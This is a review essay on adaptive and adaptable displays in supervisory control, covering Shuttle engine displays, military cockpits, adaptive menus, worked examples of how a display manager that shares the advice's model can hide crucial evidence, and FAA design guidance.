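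But drivers refused only nine of the 240 takeover requests in the experiment. Refusing was also not clearly right, since a driver may still need to take over even if the robot's announcement gets a detail wrong. The result shows that explanations can affect how people respond to unreliable automation, but not that drivers made better decisions when they had to ask for them.

### Operator control against automatic changes

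None of these experiments included an adaptive display, so they cannot show whether an operator or a display manager chooses better. *A Comparison of Static, Adaptive, and Adaptable Menus* (Findlater and McGrenere, 2004) reports the closest comparison in an ordinary user interface. Twenty-seven students made a long series of selections from menus with four items in a special section at the top. In the static menu, these items never changed. In the adaptive menu, software filled the section with the items the student had used most often or most recently. In the adaptable menu, students filled it themselves.

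The static menu was faster than the adaptive one. Under some conditions, the adaptable menu was also faster than the adaptive one and about as fast as the static one. Most students preferred the adaptable menu. An item that moves without warning can slow a user down, and a panel that opens by itself may do the same if it displaces what the operator was reading.

Two features of the experiment gave the static and adaptable menus an advantage over the automatic one. Findlater and McGrenere knew which items students would need and put the four most frequent at the top of the static menu, whereas a cockpit designer cannot know which faults will occur. Students also arranged the adaptable menu during a break, so choosing did not interrupt their work.

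In *Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces*, Gajos, Everitt and colleagues (2008) found that people performed better with an adaptive interface, and used it more, when its predictions were more accurate. Greater accuracy and greater predictability each made them more satisfied. A poor result for one adaptive menu is therefore weak evidence against adaptive displays with better triggers.

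Sauer and colleagues compared operator-controlled and automatic changes in the level of automation, in a setting closer to supervisory work. They had 36 people run a simulated process-control system for four hours, partly in noisy conditions. Some participants changed the level themselves. For the others, the system changed it in response either to events or to the operator's performance.

Johnson (2025) recounts in *Teaming With Technology* that no arrangement had a clear advantage in performance. Operators who controlled the level themselves managed the system more actively and felt more confident. When the operator's performance triggered the changes, operators reported more workload, fatigue and anxiety than under the other two arrangements. Johnson suggests that operators can experience such changes as a correction.

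A display that opened after every mistake might cause similar discomfort. But Sauer and colleagues changed how the work was divided between the operator and the automation. This is a larger intervention than showing more information, because it alters what the operator has to do, while an open panel can be ignored. The experiment gives a reason to be careful with triggers based on performance, but it provides little evidence about whether an adaptable display helps people catch wrong advice.

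Johnson's own meta-analysis of 35 studies found moderate average improvements in performance and lower workload with changing levels of automation. However, these averages combine changes made by the system with changes made by the operator, and compare both with fixed automation or manual control, so they do not show which is better either.

*How operators make use of wide-choice adaptable automation* (2017) combines data from five further experiments with the same kind of simulation, in which 154 operators could choose from up to six levels of automation. About 95% used one level more than half the time. Operators generally preferred the intermediate levels, rarely switched, and made small changes when they did.

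Similarly, in the vehicle task, 16 of the 73 students in the first experiment and 33 of the 88 in the second either never opened the graphs or always did. For these students, the adaptable display was in effect fixed at the level of detail they preferred. That level may suit the person, but it does not change when a particular recommendation is wrong.

### Trust but Verify

A display can help people decide when to ask for the detail without opening it for them. *A "Trust But Verify" Design for Course of Action Displays* (St. John, Manes and Osga, 2002) proposes such a display for naval officers choosing which aircraft to send to intercept an unidentified intruder. Software evaluates the available aircraft and recommends one, and the officer decides.

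The design starts from the observation that some failures are predictable. A system that warns drivers when they are too close to the car ahead may not account for freshly oiled roads, which increase stopping distances. A driver who knows this can be more careful on such a road. St. John and colleagues call this "Conditional Trust", and group the conditions that affect it into three categories:

- Data quality covers missing or unreliable information, such as a broken data link or a sensor affected by the weather.
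- Algorithm quality covers the limits of the method, including situations its designers did not plan for and factors it leaves out.
- User quality covers the operator's skill, workload and fatigue, since a tired operator may do worse than imperfect automation.

The most essential information, including signs that the data or algorithm may be unreliable, should stay visible without any action by the operator. St. John and colleagues were unsure whether the display should also show the user's own condition.

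The operator then checks the recommendation as thoroughly as the situation requires, which the paper calls "Qualitative Verification". A quick check might confirm that the recommended aircraft looks suitable. A more careful one would compare its scores with those of the alternatives, and a deeper one would examine the data behind those scores. Officers could also propose their own plans and have the software check them for problems. Even a busy officer can make the quick check, because the information for it is always on the screen.

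To decide what the software should consider, St. John and colleagues interviewed four former naval personnel and identified 14 factors. They reduced these to four: the distance to the interception point, the weapons on board, the fuel remaining, and whether a tanker aircraft was available for refuelling. Other factors, such as the pilot's experience, could still change the decision. Officers could record these in electronic sticky notes beside each option, where they or the next shift would see them.

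St. John and colleagues then compared four layouts, rating each on seven criteria, such as how easily an officer could read the map or compare the options. The layouts showed the scores either in a table or as small graphs whose shape showed each aircraft's strengths and weaknesses, and placed them either on the map or below it. The table on the map rated best, with four favourable ratings and no unfavourable ones. The graphs on the map made it easier to relate an option to its location, but harder to compare one factor, such as fuel, across several aircraft.

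These ratings come from the designers' own analysis, which gives each criterion equal weight. The paper reports no test of whether officers make better decisions with any of the layouts. It leaves such tests to future work, along with indicators for missing and unreliable data, which are central to the idea of Conditional Trust.

A visible warning sign may not be enough. In Okamura and Yamada's drone experiment, a constant reliability indicator did not make people inspect significantly more checkpoints by hand during the storm. An indicator that names the source of the problem might work better, since it would tell the operator what to check. In the vehicle task, for instance, the screen could permanently show that the Recommender had received no rain data. But it could not give such a warning if the Recommender had received data about the rain and failed to account for it.

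Tatasciore and colleagues suggest another aid for deciding when to ask, a display of how difficult each mission is, perhaps based on how well the operator has handled similar missions. Operators would still choose whether to open the graphs, but the software would influence that choice. If it gave a low difficulty score to a mission on which the Recommender had missed an important condition, it could discourage the operator from looking at the evidence.

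## In what sense is an adaptive display more automation, and what new errors does it cause?

An operator who sees a misleading difficulty score knows that the graphs are closed and can still open them. An adaptive display makes that choice for the operator. This counts as automation because the software controls which evidence the operator has when deciding, even though opening or closing a panel does not fly an aircraft or stop an engine. It also leads to mistakes that a fixed screen would not cause.

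### Four stages in one change of the screen

Vista, the display system for Shuttle engine burns, went through all four stages of automation whenever it opened a panel:

1. It acquired information by reading the pressure sensors and other instruments.
2. It analysed this information by calculating the probability of each fault.
3. It decided whether to show more detail by comparing a probability with a threshold.
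4. It carried out the decision by expanding the panel.

Other display managers differ mainly in what they measure and infer. For example, the one in the armour experiment by Akash and colleagues measured choices and response times and inferred trust and workload.

Vista-II's advice about the burn stopped one stage earlier, at ranking the options. The operator chose one and carried it out. A decision-support system that only gives advice can therefore contain a display manager that acts without the operator's approval. In this respect, the display manager is more automated than the system it helps the operator supervise.

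Two common ways to keep a person involved in an automated decision are to require their approval or to let them veto it. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, illustrate both with the Patriot missile system. In its semi-automatic mode, an operator must approve each launch. In its automatic mode, the operator has about 15 seconds to reject the computer's decision. A display manager usually offers neither safeguard. The operator can see when it opens a panel and can close the panel again, but nothing on the screen shows when it has decided to keep a panel closed, so the operator can't approve or reject that decision.

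A display is more automated when its software filters out more information. Cummings and colleagues compare two screens for assigning missiles to missions, both of which leave the final choice to the operator. One shows detailed data with a little filtering. The other shows a graphical summary after a search algorithm has narrowed down the options, which puts it one level higher on a ten-level scale of automation. In preliminary results, military personnel found that the detailed screen caused too much work, but that the summary lacked the detail they needed to understand the problem completely.

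*Dynamically Adaptive Interfaces* (Bennett, 1997) quotes a similar point about the flight director, a cockpit display that tells pilots how to steer. Pilots still move the controls, but "the computer is controlling through the pilot". A display manager that shows evidence instead of commands influences the operator less directly, but its influence can still be decisive, as when the Shuttle operator halts the burn because of the pressure trend.

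Without a display manager, operators have to find the relevant information themselves, and they sometimes fail. In a chapter of *Automation Technology and Human Performance* (Scerbo and Mouloua, 1999), Duley and Parasuraman cite an evaluation of flight-planning tools in which three of 20 airline dispatchers never looked at a separate display of turbulence that directly affected the proposed route. Automating the search for information can therefore be worthwhile.

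Air traffic controllers nevertheless want to keep most of this work. Duley and Parasuraman describe a survey that asked American and British controllers how a future system should present 69 kinds of information during various tasks. Controllers generally wanted an item either always on the screen or available on request. They were willing to let the system decide when to show an item in only a few cases, such as the projected amount of traffic in their sector. The survey recorded preferences, so it doesn't show which arrangement would work best.

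### When the model is wrong

A display manager may rely on the same model as the advice it is meant to help the operator check. In the Shuttle example, the pressure trend raises the probability of a real failure from 20% to 70%, so an operator who sees it should halt the burn. If the trend is instead a sign of a leak that the designers left out of the model, an experienced operator would recognise the leak, but the model would still put the probability of a real failure at 20%.

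| | Correct model | Model without the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of failure, given all the data | 70% | 20% |
| Best action without the trend | Continue | Continue |
| Best action with the trend | Halt | Continue |
| Calculated value of showing the trend | 38 | 0 |
| Real value of the operator's decision | 68 | 30 |

Under the faulty model, the trend would not change the decision, so showing it has no value, and the display manager hides it if reading it takes any time. The operator continues the burn and loses 38 points of expected value, which is what showing the trend would have been worth under a correct model. The arithmetic is correct, so checking it would not reveal the problem.

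Predicting the operator's behaviour more accurately would make matters worse, because the system would be more likely to hide the evidence that prompts the correct response. Suppose the display manager uses EVDI, the measure based on what the operator is likely to do, and correctly predicts that this operator will halt after seeing the trend. The faulty model values halting at 48 and continuing at 80, so the trend's EVDI is −32, even if reading it takes no time.

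If a fixed display included the trend, the same faulty model would still recommend continuing the burn, but the operator could look at the trend and disagree. In the adaptive display, the gap in the model that causes the wrong advice also keeps the trend hidden. A simpler trigger that opens the panel when the probability of a fault passes a threshold would fail in the same way, because the probability never rises.

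Vista's permanent readings and Vista-II's manual override limited this danger, but they help an operator who already suspects a problem more than one who takes the closed panel to mean that the trend shows nothing important.

The problem is also less severe if the trigger uses a separate source of information. For example, an eye tracker can detect whether an operator has looked at a changed area regardless of whether the advice about that area is right. Such a trigger can still fail, but it is not particularly likely to fail at the same time as the advice.

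### What silence means

When a display manager shows extra detail only in some cases, the lack of extra detail in other cases suggests to operators that the advice is sound. How far they should rely on this depends on how many errors in the advice the display manager fails to flag.

In this invented example, a decision aid makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. The trigger opens the detailed display for 80 of the wrong recommendations and, by mistake, for 90 of the right ones.

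| | Prompt | No prompt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Right advice | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

When the display gives no prompt, the advice is wrong in 20 of 830 cases, or 2.4%. The overall error rate is 10%, so an operator with limited time has good reason to check less when the display stays closed. But an operator who checks only after a prompt will accept all 20 errors, which may be the ones that matter most if the task is to prevent a rare disaster.

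A constant display gives the operator a chance to catch every error, although an operator who has to examine 1,000 recommendations may examine each one superficially. The two displays can be compared with three quantities:

- *s* is the trigger's sensitivity, meaning here the share of wrong recommendations that set it off.
- *c*₁ is the share of wrong recommendations that the operator catches after a prompt.
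- *c*₀ is the share that the operator catches with a constant display.

If operators check only when prompted, the adaptive display catches more errors if

*s* × *c*₁ > *c*₀

If an adaptive display has a sensitivity of 80%, an operator who catches 90% of errors after a prompt catches 72 out of 100 overall. This is slightly better than catching 70 with a constant display. If the operator catches more than 80 with the constant display, the adaptive one cannot match it, even if the operator catches every error that triggers a prompt.

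The experiment by Gegoff and colleagues suggests that this condition is hard to meet. With the fuller vehicle display always on, people rejected 76% of wrong advice from the less reliable Recommender and 65% from the more reliable one. To meet the condition with a trigger that has 80% sensitivity, people would have to reject more than 95% and 81% of wrong advice, respectively, after a prompt. The prompt would also have to help them find the error. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft tested confidence labels, which did not measurably help people do this.

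Rejecting all the flagged advice would not solve the problem, because 90 of the 170 flagged recommendations in the example are right. If there are only two options, as in the vehicle task, an operator who rejects everything flagged and accepts everything else makes 890 correct decisions, compared with 900 for an operator who ignores the prompts and accepts all the advice.

Operators may of course check some advice without a prompt. If they catch a share *c*₂ of the errors that the trigger misses, the condition becomes

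*s* × *c*₁ + (1 − *s*) × *c*₂ > *c*₀

Catching 30% of the missed errors would add six to the total in the example. The inequality also leaves out the time saved. An adaptive display that catches slightly fewer errors might still be preferable if the operator has to study only 170 recommendations and can spend the time saved on other important work.

The trigger's sensitivity is hard to measure when the trigger uses the same model as the advice. Suppose designers test it on faults they know about, and it detects 80% of them. If half of the wrong recommendations in service come from faults missing from the model, and the trigger detects none of these, it catches only 40 of the 100 errors. Operators who check only when prompted can therefore catch at most 40% of the errors. Of the 870 recommendations shown without a prompt, 60 are wrong, or 6.9%, which is almost three times the rate that the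 tests suggested.

Making the decision aid more reliable causes a different problem, because a larger share of the prompts are false alarms. If only ten of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and the trigger works as well as in the original example, it flags eight of the wrong recommendations and 99 of the correct ones. About 12 of every 13 prompts are then false alarms, and operators may stop taking the prompts seriously.

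Parasuraman and Hancock work through the same problem for car collision warnings in another chapter of Scerbo and Mouloua's volume. Their example system detects 99.23% of impending collisions and gives a false alarm in only 0.5% of harmless situations. If one situation in 1,000 would lead to a collision, only about one alarm in six is genuine. They argue that more than half of alarms should be genuine for people to pay attention to them. A designer can raise the proportion by requiring stronger evidence before the alarm goes off, but the system will then miss more collisions. The equivalent change to a display manager would make its prompts more credible, but users could be less sure that nothing needed their attention when no prompt appeared.

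The operator therefore has to calibrate trust in both the decision aid and the display manager. Someone may rightly doubt the Recommender but trust the display manager to open the graphs whenever the Recommender's advice is questionable. While the graphs stay closed, this person behaves just like someone who trusts the Recommender completely.

Operators learn more from experience about false prompts than about missed errors. When a panel opens unnecessarily, they can examine the evidence and find nothing wrong. They discover that a closed panel should have opened only if they check anyway or learn the outcome later. In the original example, an operator would have to check about 40 unflagged recommendations to find one error on average, so finding none in 40 would be weak evidence that the trigger misses nothing.

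De Waard and Brookhuis, in Scerbo and Mouloua's volume, describe a simulator experiment on automated driving. Another car suddenly merged extremely close in front of the automated vehicle, which did not react. No alarm sounded, so drivers could recognise the failure only from the lack of a response and a dashboard light that had gone out. Half of them never responded, and another 14% responded very late. These percentages do not apply directly to adaptive displays, because this system controlled the car instead of selecting information and drivers had little time. But the experiment shows that when automation fails without a warning, operators may fail to react even if the danger is in plain view.

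### A display that switched when pilots made mistakes

The display manager's task was easier in Bennett's 1997 study for the US Air Force because it could measure the pilot's errors directly. Two experienced Air Force pilots flew a simulated F-16 close to the ground for about three and a half minutes. They had to follow a set path and reach each waypoint on time.

The baseline interface had conventional scales for heading, altitude and airspeed. The advanced interface used two rectangles to show how the pilot should steer and whether to speed up or slow down. It also had a control stick that became harder to move in the wrong direction.

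The adaptive interface started with the conventional scales. It switched to the advanced display and stick when the aircraft was more than 500 feet to either side of its course, more than 50 feet too high or low, or more than ten seconds off schedule. The scales then dimmed but stayed on the screen.

If the error hovered around one of these limits, the display could have switched back and forth. Bennett therefore added a rule, which a fixed display wouldn't need, to delay the return of the old display. After an altitude error of more than 50 feet, for example, the pilot had to bring the error within 40 feet or keep it slightly inside the 50-foot limit for ten seconds.

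Each pilot completed three sessions after training, in both calm and turbulent air. The table shows the statistically significant differences from the baseline.

| Measure | Advanced interface | Adaptive interface |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways error in turbulence | Better in all three sessions | Better in all three sessions |
| Sideways error in calm air | Better in the first two sessions | Better in the first session |
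| Altitude error | Better in all three sessions | Better in the first session |
| Timing error | Worse | No difference |
| Workload | No difference | No difference |

The adaptive interface did not differ significantly from the advanced one on any measure. Bennett takes this as an encouraging sign that a display can change during a task without disrupting skilled behaviour, but a study with only two pilots could easily have missed a real disadvantage. The results give no evidence that switching was better than leaving the advanced interface on, and the adaptive interface's advantage over the baseline lasted through fewer sessions than the advanced interface's.

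The timing results show that an adaptive display can make one part of a task harder while helping with another, even when the trigger has correctly identified the operator's problem. All the interfaces calculated the correct speed in the same way, but pilots found the speed harder to read from the rectangles than from the conventional scale. When a pilot drifted off course, the steering guidance improved, but the more readable speed display faded.

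Bennett also warns of what Earl Wiener called "clumsy" automation, which adds work when people are already busy. Adaptive displays are prone to this because the faults and mistakes that trigger them often come at demanding moments. The study found no increase in workload, but it was not a severe test. Bennett acknowledges that the simulation had neither the large amount of information nor the shortage of display space that make an adaptive display attractive.

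### What adaptive menus show

Researchers have studied self-changing screens more thoroughly in ordinary software. Mitchell and Shneiderman's *Dynamic versus static menus* (1989) compared a fixed alphabetical menu with one that kept moving frequently used items to the top, which should have saved time. People instead performed worse with the changing menu, felt disoriented by the changes, and strongly preferred the fixed one.

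This account comes from Gajos, Czerwinski and colleagues (2006), in *Exploring the Design Space for Adaptive Graphical User Interfaces*, who then tested different ways of presenting automatic choices. They modified the toolbars in Microsoft Word in three ways:

- The split interface copied useful buttons to an extra toolbar and left the originals in place.
- The moving interface took buttons out of pop-up menus and put them on the main toolbar, which shifted the buttons already there.
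- The highlighting interface coloured useful buttons magenta.

In the first experiment, 26 people edited documents and completed flowcharts with each of these interfaces and with an unchanging one. They preferred the split interface and found the highlighting distracting and of little benefit. Some complained that the moving interface disoriented them. Task times varied too much to show a clear advantage for any interface.

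The second experiment isolated the mechanical part of the work by having eight expert users find and press a series of specified buttons as quickly as possible. They were significantly faster with the split interface than with the unchanging one. The moving interface gave a smaller advantage that fell just short of statistical significance, even though it should have saved the most steps. Both adaptive interfaces worked better when they predicted the next button correctly 70% of the time rather than 30%.

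People also relied more on the extra toolbar when its predictions were more accurate. When a button appeared both there and in its usual place, they used the toolbar copy 93% of the time with the more accurate predictions and 81% of the time with the less accurate ones. They had apparently learned how far to trust the software that chose the buttons.

Results for adaptive menus conflict, and some of the conflict may come from differences in how often the layout changes. Gajos and colleagues point out that an earlier menu by Sears and Shneiderman, which changed only once per session, improved performance. A similar menu by Findlater and McGrenere, which could change after every selection, was slower than a fixed menu. A display that responds to every small change in a probability might have the same problem.

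The better an adaptive display predicts what people need, the less they may learn about the rest of the system. *Design Space and Evaluation Challenges of Adaptive Graphical User Interfaces* (Findlater and Gajos, 2009) describes experiments in which accurate adaptive menus made people faster but less aware of the features they hadn't used. In a follow-up study, people who had worked with highly accurate menus did worse on new tasks. A flight controller whose display always opens the right panel for routine faults might be slow to find the right one in an unfamiliar emergency.

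The menu results apply best to layout. Like menu users, operators learn where to look, so a panel that moves familiar readings is likely to slow them down. Experienced operators might be slowed more than the people in these experiments, because they have had longer to learn the old positions. Vista avoided part of this problem by keeping its panels in the same order when they expanded.

The results are a poor guide to the danger of hiding information, and Findlater and Gajos explicitly exclude systems that adapt information content from their review. A person looking for the "Bold" button knows that it exists and notices when it is missing, but an operator may not know that a hidden pressure trend is important. A bad prediction in a menu also delays the user by only a second or two and is obvious immediately, whereas a hidden reading can lead to a serious mistake much later.

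### Drawing attention to one thing and away from another

A display manager can change what operators notice without removing anything from the screen. In *Heuristic Automation for Decluttering Tactical Displays*, St John, Smallman and colleagues (2005) tested this with 27 experienced US Navy personnel, who monitored a crowded airspace and responded to threatening aircraft in a realistic simulation of air defence. An algorithm continuously assessed the threat from each aircraft and dimmed the symbols of the less threatening ones.

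Participants' responses to threatening aircraft were 25% more timely with the dimmed symbols than with an ordinary display. The improvement was greatest for threats farther from the centre of the display. Of the 27 participants, 25 preferred the version with dimming. Dimming had very little effect on which aircraft they judged significant threats.

This is the clearest evidence in favour of a display that selects information automatically, because it comes from experienced operators doing a task that resembles their work. The participants did not fully trust the algorithm and spot-checked its assessments, as they should according to the calculation about silence. They could do this easily because dimmed aircraft were still visible in their correct positions. The result therefore supports making information less prominent more than removing it.

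Highlighting can help for the same reason that dimming does. Rudisill, O'Brien and colleagues tested it on realistic Space Shuttle displays in *Display Format and Highlighting Validity Effects on Search Performance*. Some displays had no highlighting, some highlighted the right item and others highlighted the wrong one. Correct highlighting helped people search the existing, poorly laid-out displays. Its effect depended on the layout, so a better layout might provide some of the same benefit.

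But even correct guidance can cause people to miss other things. In *Display signaling in augmented reality* (Yeh and Wickens, 2001), 16 military personnel piloted a simulated uninhabited aircraft and searched for camouflaged targets. The display marked some targets with cues that were either always right or right 75% of the time. The cues helped participants find targets they expected, but drew their attention away from unexpected ones.

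Yeh (2000), in *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays*, reports the same pattern and finds that the cues hurt detection of unexpected targets less when they were only partly reliable. The dissertation and the article probably draw on some of the same work, so they shouldn't count as fully independent evidence.

An operator can follow a cue, find the target, and still miss something more important elsewhere on the screen. This error differs from a missed prompt or a false alarm because the cue is correct. Making the cue more accurate might not help, since people have more reason to concentrate on a cue that is always right. An experiment that counts only cued targets would show an improvement but would not measure what operators missed elsewhere.

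Users' expectations may explain why the naval display fared better. Its users were looking for threatening aircraft, and its algorithm rated the threat posed by every aircraft, whereas the cues in Yeh and Wickens's experiment did not mark the unexpected targets. An adaptive display for engine faults would share the naval display's advantage for faults its designers anticipated, but would be more likely to draw attention away from a fault they had not anticipated.

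### Does a fixed layout hide things too?

A defender of adaptive displays can reply that fixed displays also leave information out. The designer of a fixed display decided what to hide long before the emergency, without knowing what the operator would face. Duley and Parasuraman make part of this point when they describe static information management as predetermined by the designer.

The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant shows how serious such an omission can be. According to Cummings and colleagues, a relief valve stuck open and let coolant escape, but nothing in the control room showed this. No instrument showed the coolant level in the reactor core either, so operators inferred it from the level in another part of the system, the pressurizer, and thought it was acceptable. Hundreds of alarms and warnings also overwhelmed them. The operators' actions made the situation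 worse, and part of the core melted.

A fixed layout can also require operators to look for information that an adaptive one would show them. Mosier and colleagues describe an engine fire on an American Airlines MD-82 in 2007. A cockpit light warned the pilots that a starter valve was open, but they were unsure what the light meant and did not consult the relevant checklist in their handbook. A system like ECAM might have shown them that checklist.

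The reply is right that a fixed display is not neutral. An adaptive display should be compared with a real fixed screen, with its gaps and clutter, rather than with one that shows everything the operator could need. For faults the designers anticipated, a display manager also has an advantage over the designers because it can use current readings to select what to show.

Three Mile Island, however, supports adaptive displays less strongly than it first appears to. A display manager could not have shown the coolant level in the core, because nothing measured it. Its designers would also have had to anticipate a stuck valve to write a trigger for it. With an adaptive display, the designer still chooses what to hide by selecting the instruments, the permanent readings and the triggers, and the software then makes further choices during the task.

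Operators can also learn what a fixed layout leaves out. If a screen never shows the pressure trend, a trainer can tell every operator to look it up before continuing a burn. The trend's absence is not evidence about the engine's state, because it is always missing. But if an adaptive screen usually shows the trend when it matters, operators will reasonably take its absence as a sign that the engine is fine. They then have the least reason to look for the trend when the model has missed a fault.

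A fixed screen is also easier to inspect before anyone uses it. The number of possible layouts of an adaptive display grows quickly with the number of panels, and reviewers have to consider when the display switches between them. They might approve every layout and still miss a sequence in which a useful reading disappears just before the operator needs it.

These differences matter most when the display manager removes information completely and relies on the same model as the advice. They matter much less when it dims a symbol or copies a reading to a more prominent place, since the operator can still see the original. A display manager that only adds detail to a good fixed screen hides nothing on that screen, but it can still make operators less watchful if they come to believe that anything important will appear by itself.

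## Can the adaptive layer explain itself without bringing the complexity back?

Operators are less likely to misread a closed panel if they know why the display manager closed it. The display could give a reason for each choice. During a Shuttle engine burn, for example, a line beside a closed panel might show that the probability of a fault is 20% and that the panel opens at 30%. But the operator then has to read an extra line for every panel, including those the display manager closed to save reading. If the display omits the reasons, the screen stays simple, but the operator can't tell why it has changed or whether it should have.

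If a display shows the automation's reasons only when operators need them, another component has to decide when that is, and operators may want its reasons too. Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025), in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, propose a system of this kind for people who supervise autonomous ships from the shore. It would estimate the operator's state and use the estimate to decide what to explain about the ship's decisions, and when. An operator who wondered why an explanation was missing would then have to understand the software that made the estimate. Zhang and colleagues based the proposal on a review of 100 studies and did not test it.

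This regress of explanations ends only at a layer that operators can understand without an on-screen explanation. How hard designers should look for such a layer depends on how much on-screen explanations burden operators.

### Showing pilots why the automation adapts

Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, measured this drawback with 24 US Army aviators, who averaged about 2,600 flight hours. The aviators did four tasks at once on a desktop simulator: turning off warning lights, tuning radios when they heard their callsign, keeping a drifting circle on a target, and pumping fuel between tanks.

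Software could take over any of these tasks when workload was too high and return it when workload was too low. It estimated the aviators' workload with a model that assigned a score to each of the 192 possible combinations of tasks, rather than measuring it directly. When the score for the current combination crossed an upper limit, the software picked the task whose automation should reduce workload the most. It performed the tasks imperfectly, with target scores of 80% on three of them and 85% on keeping the circle in place.

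Each aviator completed four ten-minute sessions, which combined two choices about the design:

- The rationale was either visible or hidden. In the visible version, a panel showed the estimated workload and the limits at which the software would act. In the hidden version, aviators saw only a switch for each task.
- Handoffs were either voluntary or forced. In a voluntary handoff, a switch changed colour to suggest a change, and the aviator decided. In a forced handoff, the software made the change and the aviator could not reverse it.

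Vogl and colleagues combined their measures into scores for workload, situation awareness and trust. The effect size η² is the share of the variation in a score that a design choice accounts for, excluding stable differences between the aviators.

| Combined score | Effect of a visible rationale | Effect of voluntary handoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | Higher (η² = 0.35) | Not significant |
| Situation awareness | Lower (η² = 0.29) | Higher (η² = 0.58) |
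| Trust | Not significant | Higher (η² = 0.34) |

Vogl and colleagues conclude that a hidden rationale with voluntary handoffs works best, and a visible rationale with forced handoffs works worst. They advise designers to hide the rationale by default during demanding phases of flight, and to show it only in selected phases, in training or on request. But the experiment did not test this advice, because the rationale panel was either on the screen for a whole session or absent, and no aviator could call it up.

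The averages for individual measures also contradict part of the conclusion. The next table combines voluntary and forced handoffs. Higher values are better in the first four rows.

| Measure | Rationale hidden | Rationale visible | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension (0 to 1) | 0.78 | 0.70 | Yes |
| Projection (0 to 1) | 0.29 | 0.63 | Yes |
| Multitasking coefficient | 0.63 | 0.80 | Yes |
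| Score for monitoring the lights | 65.2 | 67.5 | Yes |
| Workload rating during the task (1 to 10) | 5.2 | 5.3 | No |
| Workload rating afterwards (0 to 100) | 61.4 | 61.0 | No |

The aviators answered questions while the simulation was frozen, which measured their comprehension (understanding the situation) and projection (predicting what comes next). Vogl and colleagues report that comprehension was better without the panel. They also write that hiding the panel improved projection and that showing it worsened multitasking and monitoring, but their averages show the opposite for all three. Either the averages or the interpretation must be wrong. One possible cause is principal components analysis, which they used to merge the measures, because it does not by itself determine whether a high combined score means high or low workload.

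The study is therefore good evidence that the panel changed how the aviators worked, but it only weakly supports the claim that the panel made the work harder. The aviators themselves noticed hardly any difference in workload. The panel also let them adjust some of the software's decision-making, so any extra burden could have come from these controls as well as from the explanation.

Explanations from the adaptive layer could still burden users. Bond and Glenister compared low, medium and high transparency in a fishing task. Participants became overwhelmed as transparency increased, while their performance and situation awareness stayed the same.

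### Who makes the change?

The case for voluntary handoffs is stronger, although some of the benefit may come from how Vogl and colleagues measured it. Average comprehension was 0.84 with voluntary handoffs and 0.64 with forced ones. One comprehension question was about which tasks had been automated in the previous round, which is easier to answer for someone who operated the switches. But with voluntary handoffs, aviators also scored much higher on the radio task (69 compared with 44), though their perception of the display's current state was slightly worse (0.56 compared with 0.64).

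Vogl and colleagues also say that voluntary handoffs improved trust calibration. Their main evidence is that aviators spent less time watching tasks the software was handling. For the fuel task, the only one with a significant difference, the share of viewing time fell from about 26% to 13%. This suggests greater trust, but to show better calibration, the experiment would have had to vary the software's reliability and find that trust rose and fell with it. Because the software performs only about as well as a novice, looking less could equally be a sign of over-trust.

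The closest display equivalent to a voluntary handoff would be a prompt offering a panel that the operator could accept or ignore. This would prevent unwanted screen changes, but each prompt would add a small decision, and the operator would still not see panels the software failed to offer.

Vogl and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was small, the sessions were short and the simulation was much simpler than a real mission. They also tested only the two extremes of each design choice, and an intermediate amount of explanation might have worked better than either.

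### A co-pilot that gave explanations

Explanation had a clearer benefit in research on helicopter cockpits. In *Design And Experimental Validation Of Transparent Behavior For A Workload-Adaptive Cognitive Agent*, Brand, Ebersoldt and colleagues (2018) worked on an artificial co-pilot for military missions. Assistants of this type draw the crew's attention to a neglected task, simplify the situation if the crew has too much to do, and take over a task as a last resort. Because the help changes with the crew's workload, pilots may find it hard to learn what the assistant will do. Brand and colleagues therefore made it communicate about its behaviour in a more human-like way. In an experiment with human operators, this improved situation awareness and made the assistant seem more intelligent.

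In *Transparency for a Workload-Adaptive Cognitive Agent in a Manned–Unmanned Teaming Application*, Roth, Schulte and colleagues (2020) extended the approach to mission planning and based the explanations on Chen and colleagues' three-level model of transparency. Situation awareness and performance improved. The two experiments share some researchers and test the same kind of assistant, so they are not fully independent evidence. The impression of intelligence could also encourage over-trust.

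Several differences could explain why these results look better than the Army's. The Army software could only take or return one of four tasks, and the switches showed which tasks it had taken even when the panel was hidden, so the panel had little left to explain. The helicopter assistant could intervene in many parts of a complex mission, so an unexplained intervention would have left the crew with more to work out.

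The explanations also had different subjects. The Army panel described the trigger (a workload score and its limits), which gave the aviators no information about the lights, radios or fuel. The helicopter explanations described the assistant's support for the mission, so they probably helped the crew understand the mission too. If they appeared mainly when the assistant intervened, they would also have taken less attention than a permanent panel with a constantly changing score.

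The results may differ less than they seem to. If the averages in the Army report are right, the panel more than doubled projection scores, which fits the helicopter results.

No experiment has separated these explanations. A direct test could give the same pilots the workload panel in one session and a single line about each intervention in another. Until such a test is done, the safer choice is a short reason that also describes the task, such as "only one of two pressure sensors has dropped". The operator can check this against the instruments and use it to decide what to do, but can do neither with "workload above limit".

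### What US regulators recommend

The most detailed official advice is in *Automation*, a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's 2003 human-factors design standard. The chapter warns that automation with poor feedback is "silent" and can surprise its users. It requires a highly consistent interface, which designers can achieve by presenting information in predictable locations. It also requires them to test automation in normal operation and when it fails. For an adaptive display, this would mean testing what operators do when the display manager hides the wrong information.

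The chapter's advice on adaptation is harder to follow. It says automation should not adapt unexpectedly or when the user may not want help, but should step in once the user is ignoring a critical amount of information. A user who is doing that is unlikely to expect a change. The automation should also give the most help when workload is highest, yet avoid interrupting then. The chapter also recommends automatically rearranging information according to the system's status, which conflicts with keeping it in predictable locations unless it moves only within a fixed area.

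The FAA's design standard uses "shall" for rules and "should" for recommendations, and most of its advice on adaptation uses "should". Because the standard is not a federal regulation, even its "shall" rules are binding only if a contract or another legal requirement makes them apply.

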